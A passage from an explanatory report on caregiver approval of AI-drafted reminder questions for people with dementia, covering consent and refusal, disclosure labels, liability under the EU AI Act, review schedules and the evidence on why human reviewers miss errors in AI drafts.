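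Disputed facts are harder to handle. Suppose Luis's mother believes she still has a car, but he sold it in the spring. The model drafts "Are your car keys on the hook?" because her old profile mentions them. Luis could replace this with "The car is at the garage", which would avoid an argument but is false. A bereavement counsellor interviewed by Oh and colleagues said that people with dementia need tailored strategies, such as redirecting, and that automatic empathy isn't enough. But redirecting doesn't require a lie. "Luis will drive you to the shop at ten" is true and gives her something to look forward to.

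Sometimes the person is right to dispute the profile. Luis wrote that his mother worries about money, as if this were a symptom. She might say that she worries because Luis manages her account and never shows her the statements. If only Luis can see or change the profile, the model will keep treating her complaint as a sensitivity to work around. She or another relative should be able to read the profile and add a correction.

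A message can also put pressure on the person. "Have you signed the form on the table?" is short, clear and about something visible, so it would meet most of the drafting rules. But if the form transfers the house to Luis, the message shouldn't be sent, and repeating it every morning in the same pleasant wording would be worse. Few caregivers will try this, and milder pressure is surely more common. For example, a tired wife schedules her husband's shower for seven because she leaves for work at eight, and the tablet presents her timetable as his routine. Meng and colleagues argue that systems requiring a caregiver's confirmation put the caregiver's judgement above the person's stated preference. When the two conflict, careful review by that same caregiver can't protect the person.

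### Consent, closed topics and refusal

The interview that produces the context profile is a good time to ask for consent, because many people with early dementia can still give it. Specific questions are more useful than "Do you agree to use this system?" They can cover who may approve messages, which subjects are private, who will see the answers, and what should happen when the person can no longer decide these things. Meng and colleagues obtained written consent from their research participants and, where someone's capacity was limited, from a caregiver as well. A home system could do the same and treat the caregiver's signature as an addition to the person's agreement.

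Early consent or refusal can go out of date. The man who would once have been angry about limited information now preferred it, so a refusal recorded two years earlier would no longer have reflected his wishes. Someone who agreed to questions about washing may also start to find them humiliating. A cautious rule would let a present objection stop a message even if the person once agreed to it. A caregiver who wanted to reopen a subject the person had closed would need the agreement of someone else, such as a second relative or a professional.

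Closed topics might include toileting, a friendship that the family dislikes, or anything about money and legal documents. The system would refuse to draft messages on these topics or send the drafts to a different approver. It would also have to hide the person's answers from the caregiver. If Luis can't see a question about a friend's visit, his mother's reply shouldn't appear in his evening report either. Complaints about the caregiver need the same treatment, because an answer like "Luis shouted at me" shouldn't go only to Luis.

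Closing a topic in advance won't prevent every unwanted message, so the person also needs a way to refuse one when it arrives. The three buttons on the *Remindful* tablet all concern the task, so none of them lets the person object to the question. A fourth button could read "Don't ask me this", and saying "Leave me alone" should also count as a refusal. Either would remove the question, and the person wouldn't have to give a reason. If the question was about the stove, the caregiver could phone or visit instead, but the tablet shouldn't repeat the question in different words, because that would make the refusal pointless.

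The same approach would have helped the man with the reminder. The app could have changed the time and told his family, who could have asked him about it if they were concerned. For a few things, such as strictly timed medicines, it makes sense to block a change until someone else confirms it. Meng and colleagues recommend telling people which decisions need oversight and why, and letting them mark decisions they consider their own. The explanation has to be concrete. One participant didn't fully understand a warning that told her to contact her family, but she stopped what she was doing because of it. A message such as "Ask Luis first, because this is about your heart pills" would at least give her a reason she could disagree with.

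### Telling the person who wrote the message

If the tablet shows Luis's edited question about the milk under his name alone, his mother may think he is waiting for her answer. She may not realise that anyone in the family has seen the question if it appears with no name. The label "The computer wrote this and Luis checked it" is accurate for a draft he has approved or edited, and "From Luis" is enough for a message he wrote himself. A message that nobody has approved must have a different label, because falsely telling her that Luis checked it is worse than giving her no assurance.

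She may care more about who reads her answer. A man in the study by Meng and colleagues said that after a notice about recording, "I don't dare to say everything." The notice had served its purpose, because he had learned that someone might listen and decided what to keep to himself. Another man saw a similar notice, didn't understand what recording meant and felt uneasy. "Luis will see your answer" is easier to understand than a statement about data, and the tablet can show it every time, since someone with memory loss may not remember an explanation from the first day.

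The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL lists disclosure of AI interaction among the EU AI Act obligations that took effect on 2 August 2026. This duty clearly applies to a chatbot that writes its own replies, but it is less clear whether a message counts as interaction with AI after a caregiver has read and reworded it. A label would be sensible in either case, because the person's interest in knowing that AI was involved doesn't depend on the message's legal classification.

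### Who answers for a harmful message

Suppose a caregiver approves "Is the pan in the sink?" and the person truthfully says yes, but the burner is still on and sets fire to a towel. The caregiver saw the question and sent it, but the company chose the model, put an untrained relative in charge of spotting flawed drafts, and designed a screen on which a bad draft looks just like a good one.

It seems fair to hold caregivers responsible for what they knew. Luis should answer for a message that he knew was false or that pushed his mother to sign something. The company should answer for faults that a reasonable relative wouldn't spot, and for presenting approval as a safeguard if it had never tested whether caregivers catch errors. Tapping "Approve" shouldn't transfer the company's share of the responsibility to the caregiver, whatever the terms of service say. The doctor who valued accountability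 was talking about professionals, who usually have an employer's backing. Caregivers don't, so the comparison with clinicians who approve AI-drafted messages is weak on this point.

The AI Act doesn't settle who pays for the damage. It places obligations on deployers, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, but exempts individuals whose use is purely personal and non-professional, according to its text in AGORA, a collection of AI laws. That exemption should cover a son approving messages for his mother. It doesn't cover a care agency whose staff approve drafts, because the agency's use is professional. The son may still face a claim under national law, which differs between countries. The company keeps its duties under the EU's consumer-protection and product-safety rules, which the Act leaves in place.

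Investigating a problem with a message requires a record of the original draft, the edits, the approver's name and the message the person saw. Without the original draft, nobody could tell whether the model or the caregiver introduced a mistake. The record would contain a lot about the person's private life, so consent should cover it too.

### Whether the EU's human-oversight rule reaches the home

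Article 14 of the AI Act requires designers to make high-risk AI systems that people can oversee effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. These requirements would suit an approval screen very well, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

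A system can enter that class through a regulated product or through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as remote biometric identification. Household reminders don't obviously match anything on the list. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the product route applies only if the AI is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product requires an independent conformity assessment. MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group for medical devices, applies the same test to medical AI.

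An ordinary reminder app will probably fail this test. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states that a system intended solely for user assistance or convenience has no safety function. Such a system can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that makes a gas appliance more efficient but could cause a fire if it malfunctioned. The guidelines also include serious psychological harm among the dangers to people. They don't exempt household products, although they state that many smart-home appliances will probably fall outside the high-risk class.

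The gas example doesn't apply directly to an app that only asks about the stove, because the app isn't part of the stove. The case for calling the system high-risk would be much stronger if the manufacturer built the questions into a cooker that shut off the gas depending on the answer. A system sold to manage someone's medical treatment might be a medical device, and would then be high-risk if its device class required an outside assessment. Two apps that send the same question about a pillbox could therefore face different rules because one company markets its app as a convenience and the other as treatment.

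Even where Article 14 applies, it concerns the people who oversee the system. It doesn't give the person who receives the messages a say in who approves them, or a way to refuse a message. Article 14 is also not in force yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for high-risk systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

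## Choosing which drafts to review in the time available

Even the caregiver best placed to review drafts may not have time to read them. The number of drafts would depend on how heavily a household uses reminders, which differed greatly between the two homes that Lai and Mihailidis studied.

### What happened to the reminders in two homes

In one home shared by several generations, the caregiver was a granddaughter. Tablets in the bedroom, kitchen and basement delivered 144 reminders in four weeks, and 120 of them (83%) got a response. The granddaughter called the system "a reminder for the whole house" because other relatives also noticed the reminders and acted on them. The man they were meant for didn't always realise at first that they were for him. The granddaughter wasn't sure whether he thought the sound came from the television, and he responded better once the spoken prompt included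 his name.

The other home was an apartment where a wife looked after her husband. Her brother, who lived elsewhere, helped and had the app on his phone. Over eight weeks the tablets delivered 979 reminders, and only 252 (26%) got a response. The couple were often out at appointments or delayed on the way home, and the husband sometimes did a task after its reminder had disappeared from the screen, so a missing response didn't always mean he had ignored the reminder. Across the two homes, people also struggled with the touchscreen, a clock change disrupted the timing, and at least one bedroom tablet stopped working. The wife, who called the system "a reminder for me, not for him," sometimes corrected the record because she had seen him do the task.

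Her husband was the man who became confused when the tablet asked about tasks he believed he had done. She said being asked could feel to him like "you forced me to do something." The trouble came from what had happened, or what he thought had happened, shortly before the message appeared, so better wording wouldn't have solved it. A caregiver who approved the message the previous evening couldn't have known what would happen.

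The wife had her own tablet for reading reports and explaining missed reminders, but she rarely got to either. "I couldn't find time to do it," she said. She was ill and taking medicine herself, and appointments took up much of her remaining time. Her brother wanted alerts so that he could follow up, and the granddaughter liked getting notifications at work. Approving a draft takes both time and knowledge of the day, but the caregiver who knew most about the day had the least time for the app, and the relatives who welcomed more messages from it were elsewhere.

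The study didn't test the approval of AI drafts, but its delivery counts allow a rough estimate of the time an approval step would have taken.

### How long the reviewing would take

There were 979 reminders in the couple's apartment over 56 days, or about 17 a day. If a model had drafted a follow-up question for each one and the wife had spent 20 seconds on every draft, she would have needed about six minutes a day, or nearly five and a half hours over the eight weeks. The granddaughter would have had about five drafts a day and needed less than two minutes.

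The 20 seconds is an assumption. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors at a Dutch hospital who kept a fair amount of the AI's draft took a median of 53 seconds between opening the patient's message and starting their reply. They had to read the message as well as a draft of about 50 words, so a caregiver should be quicker with a single question. But at 53 seconds each, the wife's drafts would take a quarter of an hour a day.

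The doctors also took about as long overall with the draft (a median of 153 seconds) as with a blank page (157 seconds), because the draft let them write faster but they spent longer reading first. A caregiver has even less time to gain, since without the system she wouldn't be writing 17 questions a day. She saves time only if the answers spare her some phone calls and trips to the kitchen.

Even six minutes may be hard for the wife to find, since she couldn't find time for a report. Separate notifications would interrupt her 17 times. She could instead read the next day's questions in one sitting the evening before, but she would miss anything that changed overnight.

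The wife would have reviewed many drafts that her husband never saw. *Remindful* shows a follow-up question only after the person taps Done, so at most 252 of the 979 reminders could have led to one, or fewer than five a day. The system could instead wait for the tap before drafting a question, but then the person would have to wait at the tablet while the caregiver got to her phone and reviewed the draft.

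Reusing approved questions would save more time, because household reminders repeat. The paper doesn't give the number of distinct reminders, but suppose that 40 recurring ones accounted for all 979 deliveries. If the wife approved one question for each and the system reused it, she would need about 13 minutes for the entire eight weeks. She could also spend two minutes on each question, long enough to picture her husband answering it. Glancing quickly at all 979 would take four times as long and make errors easier to miss.

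### What caregivers say they want to see

Between June and October 2025, Lai and colleagues studied a related problem in hour-long video interviews with ten caregivers and one person with early-stage dementia. Three of the caregivers looked after a spouse, three a parent and four a grandparent. The researchers showed participants questions and concern flags from the simulation and asked how much control they would want over the wording and the alerts.

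Nobody in the published excerpts asked to see everything. One caregiver said, "I don't care if she waters the plants," but did care about medication, leaving the house and the stove. Another wanted "just the things that matter", such as meals, medicines and anything unusual. Caregivers also wanted to set the alert threshold themselves and adjust it as the person's condition changed. But one expected to take the blame for a wrong guess, whoever made it: "It's you that takes on the worries of the world." That expectation gives caregivers a good reason to read every draft, even when they don't have time.

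From the interviews, Lai and colleagues built a framework called Caregiver-in-the-Loop Task Verification. It describes how a family and an AI system could work out together whether a task got done:

- The software notices a departure from routine, such as a skipped meal, and presents it as a guess with a reason attached.
- The caregiver compares the guess with other evidence, which might be the person's answer, a wet towel or a note from a professional.
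- The model condenses the evidence into a short summary that the caregiver can reword.
- Family members and professionals share the resulting record, which shows who changed what.

The caregiver can adjust the thresholds, tone and wording throughout. The researchers name alert fatigue as a likely failure. To limit the number of alerts, they suggest a filter that separates critical matters from routine ones, using priorities the caregiver chooses, and a note on each alert explaining why it appeared.

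The filter could apply to drafts as well as alerts, but the framework has no timetable for approving them. It calls for continuous oversight by the caregiver, which is more than the wife in the apartment could have given.

### Comparing four review schedules

The table shows four schedules applied to the couple's eight weeks. As before, it assumes 20 seconds per message and 40 recurring reminders. It also assumes that a quarter of the messages concern something risky.

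| Schedule | Messages read | Total time | What goes unread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review every draft | 979 | 5 hours 26 minutes | Nothing, but the day can change after the review |
| Approve reusable questions | 40 | 13 minutes | Whether each question suits the day it appears |
| Review by level of risk | About 245 | 1 hour 22 minutes | All drafts for supposedly harmless tasks |
| Sample 10% after delivery | 98 | 33 minutes | Nine messages in ten, and every message until the person has seen it |

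**Reviewing every draft** is the safest schedule in principle, and a hospital team in Berlin has done something close to this for almost two years. *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation* (Roller, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's software, which drafts messages to kidney transplant patients for staff to send, change or discard. It produced 22,157 drafts in 22 months, or about 33 a day for a team with three main nurses. The wife would have had 17 a day to review by herself. The nurses were also paid for this work, and their patients could write back or phone if a message made no sense, so their success is weak evidence that a caregiver could keep up the same schedule.

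**Approving reusable questions** takes far less time, but the Berlin system shows that staff may not use a message even when its template has been approved. A language model helped to write the templates, clinicians revised and approved them before use, and the software only fills in details such as the date of an appointment. Staff sent 90% of the appointment reminders unchanged, but didn't use 80% of the messages about abnormal readings, such as a high temperature.

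The two kinds of message differ in how much they depend on the patient's situation that day. When the nurses rewrote a message about an abnormal reading, they often added information the software didn't have, such as an earlier phone call. The 80% includes suggestions that expired, so it isn't a rejection rate. Still, it is a reason not to treat approval of a message's wording as approval to send it on any particular day.

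Household questions vary in the same way. "Is your toothbrush wet?" suits nearly every morning, but Luis's question to his mother about the milk makes sense only in a week when he has bought some. He could approve the toothbrush question for a month and have the system check with him about the milk question each Tuesday. A "not today" button would let caregivers skip a question when, for example, the washing machine is broken or the person is out for the day. They could also use it to cancel a question about a task they have just watched the person do, which might have spared the husband in the apartment some confusion.

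Approval should apply only to the exact words the caregiver read. If the model rephrases the toothbrush question every morning for variety, Luis has approved only one version. The Berlin system varies its wording more safely by rotating several approved templates, and a caregiver could likewise approve three wordings at once. Approval should end when someone changes the reminder or the relevant part of the context profile, and after a fixed period even if nothing changes.

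**Reviewing by level of risk** is closest to what the interviewed caregivers asked for. Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Care*, built an assistant for people with Alzheimer's that works roughly this way. It answers questions about medicines or allergies only from caregiver-verified records, which neither the person nor the software can change in conversation. It creates calendar entries and to-do items on request, without waiting for the caregiver, and logs them for later review. In a pilot, four women with mild to moderate impairment successfully used it to add a to-do item and a calendar entry and to check their allergy list. The pilot didn't test whether caregivers read the log. Acting without approval is also easier to justify when the person makes the request, as here, than when the system starts the conversation.

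The weakness of this schedule is the sorting of drafts. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could pick out the dangerous messages among 2,000 sent to their care teams by American patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Doctors judged that 165 of the messages described a hazard. The most cautious arrangement caught 94% of the hazards, but it passed 878 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician and missed five hazards per 1,000 messages. A less cautious one passed on 729 and missed 12. Similar results with a caregiver's drafts would barely reduce the amount the caregiver has to read.

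The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because risky household reminders are easier to identify than risky patient messages. Those patients wrote freely about symptoms, and the software had to infer the danger from the text. The caregiver has already chosen a type and a priority for each household reminder, so a simple rule can send every reminder about the stove for review without any AI judgement.

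Choosing drafts by how much the task matters can miss errors, because a trivial task can still produce a bad draft. The walk with Sam and the trip to the GO station would both count as low risk, so a caregiver who reads only the stove and medicine questions wouldn't see a draft that describes Sam, the dog, as a visitor or mentions a car that doesn't exist. It would be sensible to also review any draft that is based on a new reminder or mentions a person, place or object the caregiver hasn't approved before, however harmless the task.

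**Sampling after delivery** means that messages go out without review and someone checks a share of them later. Utah is trying a staged version with a much riskier task, renewing existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the pilot, which uses software from the company Doctronic. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner has to authorise every request. The company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random selection in the third, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctors also have to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software can handle that class alone, as Medical Economics (2026) reported when the pilot began.

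Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. The company's doctors had agreed with 91% of the software's recommendations to renew, and in most of the remaining cases a second doctor agreed with the software's recommendation. Starting with full review lets people measure how often the AI is wrong before they relax the checks.

A single household produces too few messages for this approach. If the couple's 979 reminders had been spread evenly over five types, such as meals and hygiene, no type would have reached 250 in eight weeks. Small samples also miss rare errors. If ten of the 979 messages were harmful, a 10% sample would contain one of them on average, but there is about a one in three chance that it would contain none. The caregiver would then read 98 good messages and conclude that none were harmful. A company can get a useful error rate by sampling across thousands of homes,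 but its staff won't know household details such as which Sam is a dog.

Sampling also can't protect the person who receives a faulty message, because the check happens after the message is sent. Utah's doctors can at least contact a patient about a doubtful renewal. If a caregiver finds out on Sunday that her husband went looking for a visitor after reading a question on Wednesday, she can only try to prevent it from happening again.

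For most families, the best arrangement is probably to approve recurring questions once, with care, and to individually review drafts that are new or depend on the day's events. If the couple had two such drafts a day, the total would be about 50 minutes over eight weeks, or less than a minute a day. Sampling is a useful addition, mainly for finding approved questions that have stopped working.

### When the caregiver doesn't respond

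Caregivers will sometimes find even a minute of reviewing a day too much. In *Effects of an intergenerational Kindermusik class on stress and affect*, Thro, Babcock and colleagues (2025) asked 14 caregivers of people with dementia to complete six very short surveys a day on their phones or tablets, during two separate weeks. The caregivers completed 38% of them. That figure is too low, because it counts surveys that staff at a day centre should have filled in but didn't. Caregivers completed 48% of the surveys they received by text in the late morning, at dinnertime and in the evening.

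Each survey had four questions answered on a scale from 0 to 10, so it took about as much effort as approving one or two drafts. Caregivers might respond more often when a message to their relative depends on it. But if the wife in the apartment had reviewed drafts at the rate caregivers answered the surveys, she would have left about nine a day unreviewed. A system needs a rule for these drafts, and there are four obvious options.

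The system can **hold the message**. The Berlin software does this and deletes any suggestion that staff haven't used within five days. The limit should be much shorter for household questions, since a question about brunch is useless by the evening. Holding a message usually does little harm, because the caregiver wrote the reminder and the tablet can still show it. Only the follow-up question is missing, so the family is no worse off than with an ordinary reminder app.

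The exception is when the caregiver was relying on the answer. If Luis assumes the tablet asks about the stove every evening, holding the question could lead him to believe his mother had confirmed it was off. The app should tell him it didn't ask. If the stove is dangerous, it needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone answering a phone.

The system can **send a previously approved message**. Lai and colleagues suggest default templates as a safe fallback when a model's output varies, and the same templates would work when a caregiver is busy. "Is the stove knob at off?" is a good candidate because, unlike "Is the milk in the fridge?", it still fits the kitchen from one week to the next. When Luis approves a question, he could also mark whether the system may reuse it without asking him again.

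It can **ask another relative**. In the apartment, the wife's brother had the app and wanted to help, so he might have answered when she couldn't. He could have spotted a confusing sentence, but he might not have known that the couple were stuck at the clinic. Many families have no other relative to ask, and none of the three spousal caregivers interviewed had anyone to share the work with. Help may also be less thorough than it appears. One caregiver complained that a professional was "almost copying and pasting the same notes" to save time.

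Finally, it can **send the draft anyway**. A company might prefer this because the product never seems to stall and most of the drafts would probably be fine. But approval exists because the person may be unable to tell when a message is wrong, and a draft sent when a timer expires reaches them without any human having checked it.

The drafts that caregivers don't review are also unlikely to be a random selection. Caregivers stop responding when they are ill, at the hospital or dealing with a crisis, and on those days the household's routine has probably changed too. A draft based on the usual routine is then more likely to be wrong. If a man's wife is his caregiver and she is in the hospital, the message "Has your wife finished her lunch?" could send him through the apartment looking for her.

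Automatic sending would also weaken caregivers' reviews. A caregiver who learns that messages go out whatever she does has less reason to open the next request. Unless the system records automatically sent messages separately, they will look as if she approved them.

A family could still decide that some messages don't need approval. If Luis and his mother agree that questions about watering the plants can go out unread, they accept a small risk on a topic they chose, which is reasonable. With a timer, messages on any topic can go out unread when Luis is busy.

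The acceptable rules work best in sequence. Luis gets tomorrow's new drafts at seven in the evening. If he hasn't responded by nine, the request goes to his sister, as long as their mother has agreed to involve her. If neither has answered by the time the question is due, the tablet uses a question Luis has marked as safe to repeat. If there isn't one, the tablet displays only the reminder, and Luis's app shows that no question went out.

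## Reviewing a draft and why errors get through

When Luis opens tomorrow's drafts at seven in the evening, he has to spot the bad ones. Nobody seems to have measured how often caregivers catch bad drafts. Researchers have measured this in doctors, who missed most of the errors.

### An experiment with twenty physicians

Biro, Handley and colleagues recruited 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington for *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). The physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and edited them where they saw a need. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained a serious error. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.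 The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted responses containing four errors. On average, they missed about two thirds of the errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

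Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, which is at most nine people per draft. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer found the error.

The experiment had no group of physicians who wrote replies without AI, and some of the 15 might have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug on their own. Review was a weak safeguard against these four errors, but without that comparison the results don't show how much the drafts misled the physicians.

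The setting may also have made reviewers look worse than they are at work. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, seven of them in live clinical systems. In the live pilots that reported usage, clinicians used no more than about 20% of the drafts on average. A doctor who dislikes a draft can ignore it and write the reply herself, as she did before the software arrived. A caregiver has no such routine to fall back on, so she may use more of the drafts.

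### Accepting a draft without checking it

Automation bias is the simplest explanation for an unedited error. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a study by Dratsch and colleagues that suggests how strong it can be. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product a good reputation, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

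That comparison is between good and bad suggestions, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with and without AI predictions, though on a different kind of decision. In its survey of 259 clinicians about treating acute respiratory failure, accuracy was significantly lower with wrong predictions than with none, so the wrong predictions led some clinicians away from the right answer.

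Errors also get through because correcting a draft takes more work than approving it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. Workers who were sceptical of AI overlooked fewer errors. The experiment had 2,784 participants, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many more than the studies of doctors had.

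An approval app usually has the same imbalance. Luis can approve a draft with one tap, but to edit it he has to open a keyboard and think of something better. If he is on a bus, that extra work gives him an incentive to find nothing wrong with the draft.

### How much work a correction takes

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tried to estimate how much clinicians would have to edit AI-drafted replies to patients. Their data came from 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural US health system. They used nearly all of these to train models and tested on a few hundred messages. A language model compared each AI draft with a reply a clinician had written and counted the content the clinician would have had to add or delete.

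The best drafts would have reduced the editing by only 25% to 26%, but a reply written by a different clinician would have reduced it by even less, 24%. Since two competent clinicians would also have to edit each other's replies heavily, much of the editing must come from differences in judgement and style, and a heavily edited draft was not necessarily a bad one.

Nobody timed the clinicians, so the percentages measure text rather than time. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, said in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that changing 75% of a message may take longer than writing it from scratch. He guessed that doctors need to edit less than 30% to see a substantial benefit.

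Household questions are so short that this calculation hardly applies. Luis can retype "Is the milk in the fridge?" in a few seconds. The effort is in realising that the question should be about the milk, and he has to do that whether he edits the draft or replaces it.

### Staying close to the draft

A reviewer can read a draft carefully and still rely on it too much. People start from whatever is in front of them and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring.

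Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond*, found signs of it among six cancer doctors in Boston. The doctors first wrote their own replies to messages from imaginary patients, and later edited replies that GPT-4 had drafted. Their own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160.

The content changed along with the length. GPT-4's drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to include an instruction to come in or a statement of what the doctor would do next, and more likely to include education and self-care advice. The edited replies were similar in content to the drafts and differed significantly from what the doctors had written unaided. The doctors also agreed with one another more after editing, with agreement rising from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That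 may be a real gain in consistency, but it would also happen if all the doctors kept most of the same draft.

Some of the added material was good, and the doctors considered most drafts acceptable. But in 11 of 156 ratings they judged that the draft would pose a risk of severe harm if a patient received it unedited, and in one a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the situation was, so correcting the urgency matters more than improving the wording.

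A study of six doctors answering imaginary patients can't settle the matter, and there is evidence on the other side. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics, where researchers could barely tell the notes of doctors who had AI assistance from those of doctors who hadn't. But those doctors had a patient in front of them who could correct a false impression. Luis reviews the draft alone. If it reads "Are the shopping bags empty?", he might change it to "Are both shopping bags empty?" and feel that he has improved it, although he would probably have thought of the milk first if he had started with a blank screen.

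### Missing what isn't there

Luis can see an invented car on the screen and delete it, but a missing detail is harder to catch because nothing in the draft points to it. Suppose his mother has a clinic appointment and the model drafts "Is your coat on?" The question is clear and she can answer it by looking, but it leaves out her hearing aids, which she needs to follow what the doctor tells her. Rereading the question wouldn't help Luis, because it contains no mistake. He would have to picture the appointment and work out what she needs.

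*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) shows how suggestions can discourage that kind of thinking. Experts marked medical terms in clinical text, some with automated suggestions and some without. Those without suggestions found a median of 64% of the harder compound terms, compared with 31% for those with suggestions. Everyone without suggestions marked "RV thrombus", a clot in the heart, but only 46% of those with suggestions did. The experts with suggestions corrected many of the machine's mistakes but were worse at adding terms it had missed, perhaps because a page that already has marks on it looks finished.

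Language models also tend to leave out questions that clinicians ask. In the Dartmouth data, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, and models without special adaptation did so in 2%. One draft answered a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea by suggesting that her acid reflux medicine might require a change of diet. The physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant. Someone checking the diet advice only for errors would have seen nothing wrong with it.

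A Stanford study is consistent with the idea that omissions get through review, but it adds little evidence for it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find errors in 1,570 drafts from a live system. The 132 drafts that clinicians chose to use had an average of 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in the rest, so the clinicians were filtering out bad drafts fairly well. Some omissions, such as failing to send a patient for more urgent care, were relatively more common in the drafts they used. But those drafts contained only 36 errors altogether, and the differences for omissions were about one percentage point or less, or one or two errors. The automatic checker also matched a physician's exact labels on only half of the messages in a test.

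### Expecting the next draft to be fine

If most drafts are good, a reviewer gets used to approving them. Psychologists have studied something similar by asking people to search pictures for a target that is usually absent. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

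*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they would report one, but their ability to tell a target from everything else did not consistently change. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no clear advantage over novices. The effect was larger in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right, because people came to expect nothing after a long run of "correct, nothing there".

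Reviewers may miss many errors because they get bored and their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a coloured T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10% group, although the researchers think rarity probably has some direct effect too.

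Searching for a T differs greatly from reading a message. The participants knew what they were looking for, while Luis doesn't know whether the fault will be a car, a missing hearing aid or a word his mother dislikes. He also gets almost no feedback, since a useless question looks like a success if his mother answers yes. This lack of feedback should make the effect of rarity smaller for him than in many laboratories. Rarity also can't fully explain the physicians' results, because more than one in five of their drafts had a serious error and they still missed most of those errors.

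The rarity of errors will matter more as the models improve. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts without knowing their source. Drafts from systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39 out of 5 for quality, compared with 2.95 for drafts from the hospital's existing Epic software. Both models are already old, and a caregiver using a current one might approve dozens of good questions before seeing a bad one.

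### Whether caregivers would do better

Caregivers have a large advantage over the doctors in these studies because they know the recipient. Luis knows without looking it up that his mother has no car. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people relied more on a machine's output the harder it was to check, and many household facts are very easy to check. The text is also far shorter, at six words rather than 169, so an error is easier to notice.

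The same review reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do. A caregiver could count as either a specialist or a beginner, depending on what needs checking. Luis knows Sam better than anyone, but he is a beginner at judging whether an empty laundry basket shows that the washing is done, because nobody has taught him to ask what a yes answer would prove. These are different skills, and caregivers could easily be excellent at catching false facts and poor at catching bad questions.

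Small errors are also harder to catch than large ones. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors among an AI's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. Bad household questions tend to look like small errors. For example, "Is the laundry basket empty?" would be right if it named a different object.

Tiredness and interruptions probably make caregivers miss more errors, though none of these experiments tested either. The physicians in Biro's study had agreed to sit down and review messages, while the wife in the *Remindful* apartment couldn't find time for a report. If people's minds wander when they are paid to search for coloured letters, hers would probably wander too after many questions in one day.

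The two-thirds figure is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't reliably predict how many errors a caregiver will miss. A caregiver could miss far fewer than two-thirds of the false facts, and more than two-thirds of the questions that sound sensible but check the wrong thing.

### How many errors would go out

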